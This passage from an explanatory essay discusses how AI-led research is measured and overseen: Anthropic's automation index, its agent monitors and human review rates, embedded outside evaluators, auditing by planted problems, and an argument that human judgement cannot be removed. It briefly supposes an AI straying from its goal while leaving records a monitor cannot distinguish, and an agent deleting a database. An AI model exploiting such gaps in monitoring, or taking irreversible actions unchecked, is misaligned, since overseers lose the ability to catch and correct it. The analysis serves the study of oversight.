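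### Anthropic's measure of its own automation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), the index uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. It rated none at AL5.

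Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its AI R&D work Claude had led, and published the result. The models based their ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, which outsiders cannot see. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

The figure could be wrong in either direction. A company may want to look advanced to investors or cautious to regulators, and its models may overrate or underrate Claude's contribution. If the ratings contained the same errors in both months, the increase would be more reliable than the 26%. People with access to the records could test the ratings by scoring a random sample without seeing the models' scores. Even a perfect index would measure only who did the work, not its quality.

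Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors its agents. About 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One automated monitor screens every action before it happens. Another reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of those. Since this monitor flags one or two transcripts per 1,000, it must process 50 to 100 million a week, so people see about one in every one to two million. At this scale, people assess very few cases individually, and nearly every check ends with a program.

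### Evaluators from outside the company

Outsiders could check both the index and the monitors. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development, and the company said it would embed evaluators from several outside organisations. They would have about the same access to internal processes, systems and data as employees (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, 2026). This is far more access than Seema Misra's expert had to Horizon. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics (Raj, *AI is now building AI*, 2026).

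These powers let evaluators look and report, but not stop a training run. An unfavourable report would matter only if Anthropic, its customers or a government acted on it. Amodei had also asked for government regulation, but President Trump rejected new rules. Anthropic would control the evaluators' access, so an organisation that wanted to stay might soften its criticism. Having several organisations helps if they work separately, because each can then contradict the others.

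A voluntary agreement to hire an auditor has the same weakness, since the company can withdraw from it. A law can make audits compulsory and specify what auditors may see, and a public register can list who is qualified to do them. Whoever admits auditors to the register becomes another arbiter. Congress added such an arbiter to American financial regulation after the Enron accounting scandal, when it created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies.

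A regulator could check AI auditors by planting known problems in a company's records and counting how many the auditors found. Random samples would be less useful because they are poorly suited to rare failures. Even if a sample showed that fewer than one transcript in 1,000 contained a serious problem, there could still be almost 50,000 such transcripts among 50 million a week.

### Whether human judgement can drop out

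Li, Liu and colleagues argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (October 2026) that people can move human judgement to a different place in an AI system but cannot remove it. They use "anchor" to mean a point where outside information, or a standard that people have authorised, enters the system. An engineer might supply the information or standard beforehand by writing a specification, an operator might do so during the work, or an institution might do so through its procedures.

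Part of their argument reaches the same conclusion as Mahran's theory of what judges can tell apart, but for monitors that read only a system's own records. If the system kept to its goal in one run and strayed from it in another, and both runs left identical records, a monitor can tell them apart only with information from outside the records.

They also work out how far apart to place checks. If each step of a task is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were correct, then *L* steps in a row are all correct with probability at least p^L. To keep this at or above a target τ, the longest stretch between checks is

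L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and a target of 50%, a check must come at least every 13 steps. With p = 0.99, every 68 steps is enough, so better systems need fewer checks.

In their example of a 100-step task, each check repairs an existing error 99% of the time. Checking every 13 steps leaves at most a 3.8% risk that some check fails, while a single check at the end has a risk of about 1%. Frequent checks look worse here because the 99% rate applies whether a person is correcting 13 steps or 100, but it seems unlikely that one person could correct 100 steps as reliably as 13. A check at the end also comes too late if an earlier step did something irreversible, such as deleting a database.

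None of this shows that a person has to do the checking, and Li and colleagues accept that programs can do much of it. But they claim that only people or institutions have the authority to set and change the goals of a system meant to serve them. This is nearly true by definition, because Li and colleagues take the system's goal to be whatever standard an authorised person or institution has set. Like Hobbes's arbitrator, that person or institution decides what the standard is, but may not be good at choosing one.

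Greenblatt's proposal keeps an anchor in this sense, because he wants the systems to remain under the authority of a group of people who would still decide long-term questions such as how to govern the Earth. But the group might give the systems one broad instruction, to work out how people can keep control of the future, and then understand very little of what followed. Li and colleagues add that people who sign off on a system's work need enough evidence, time and power to act. Under full deference they would have too little of all three, so their approval would be a formality.
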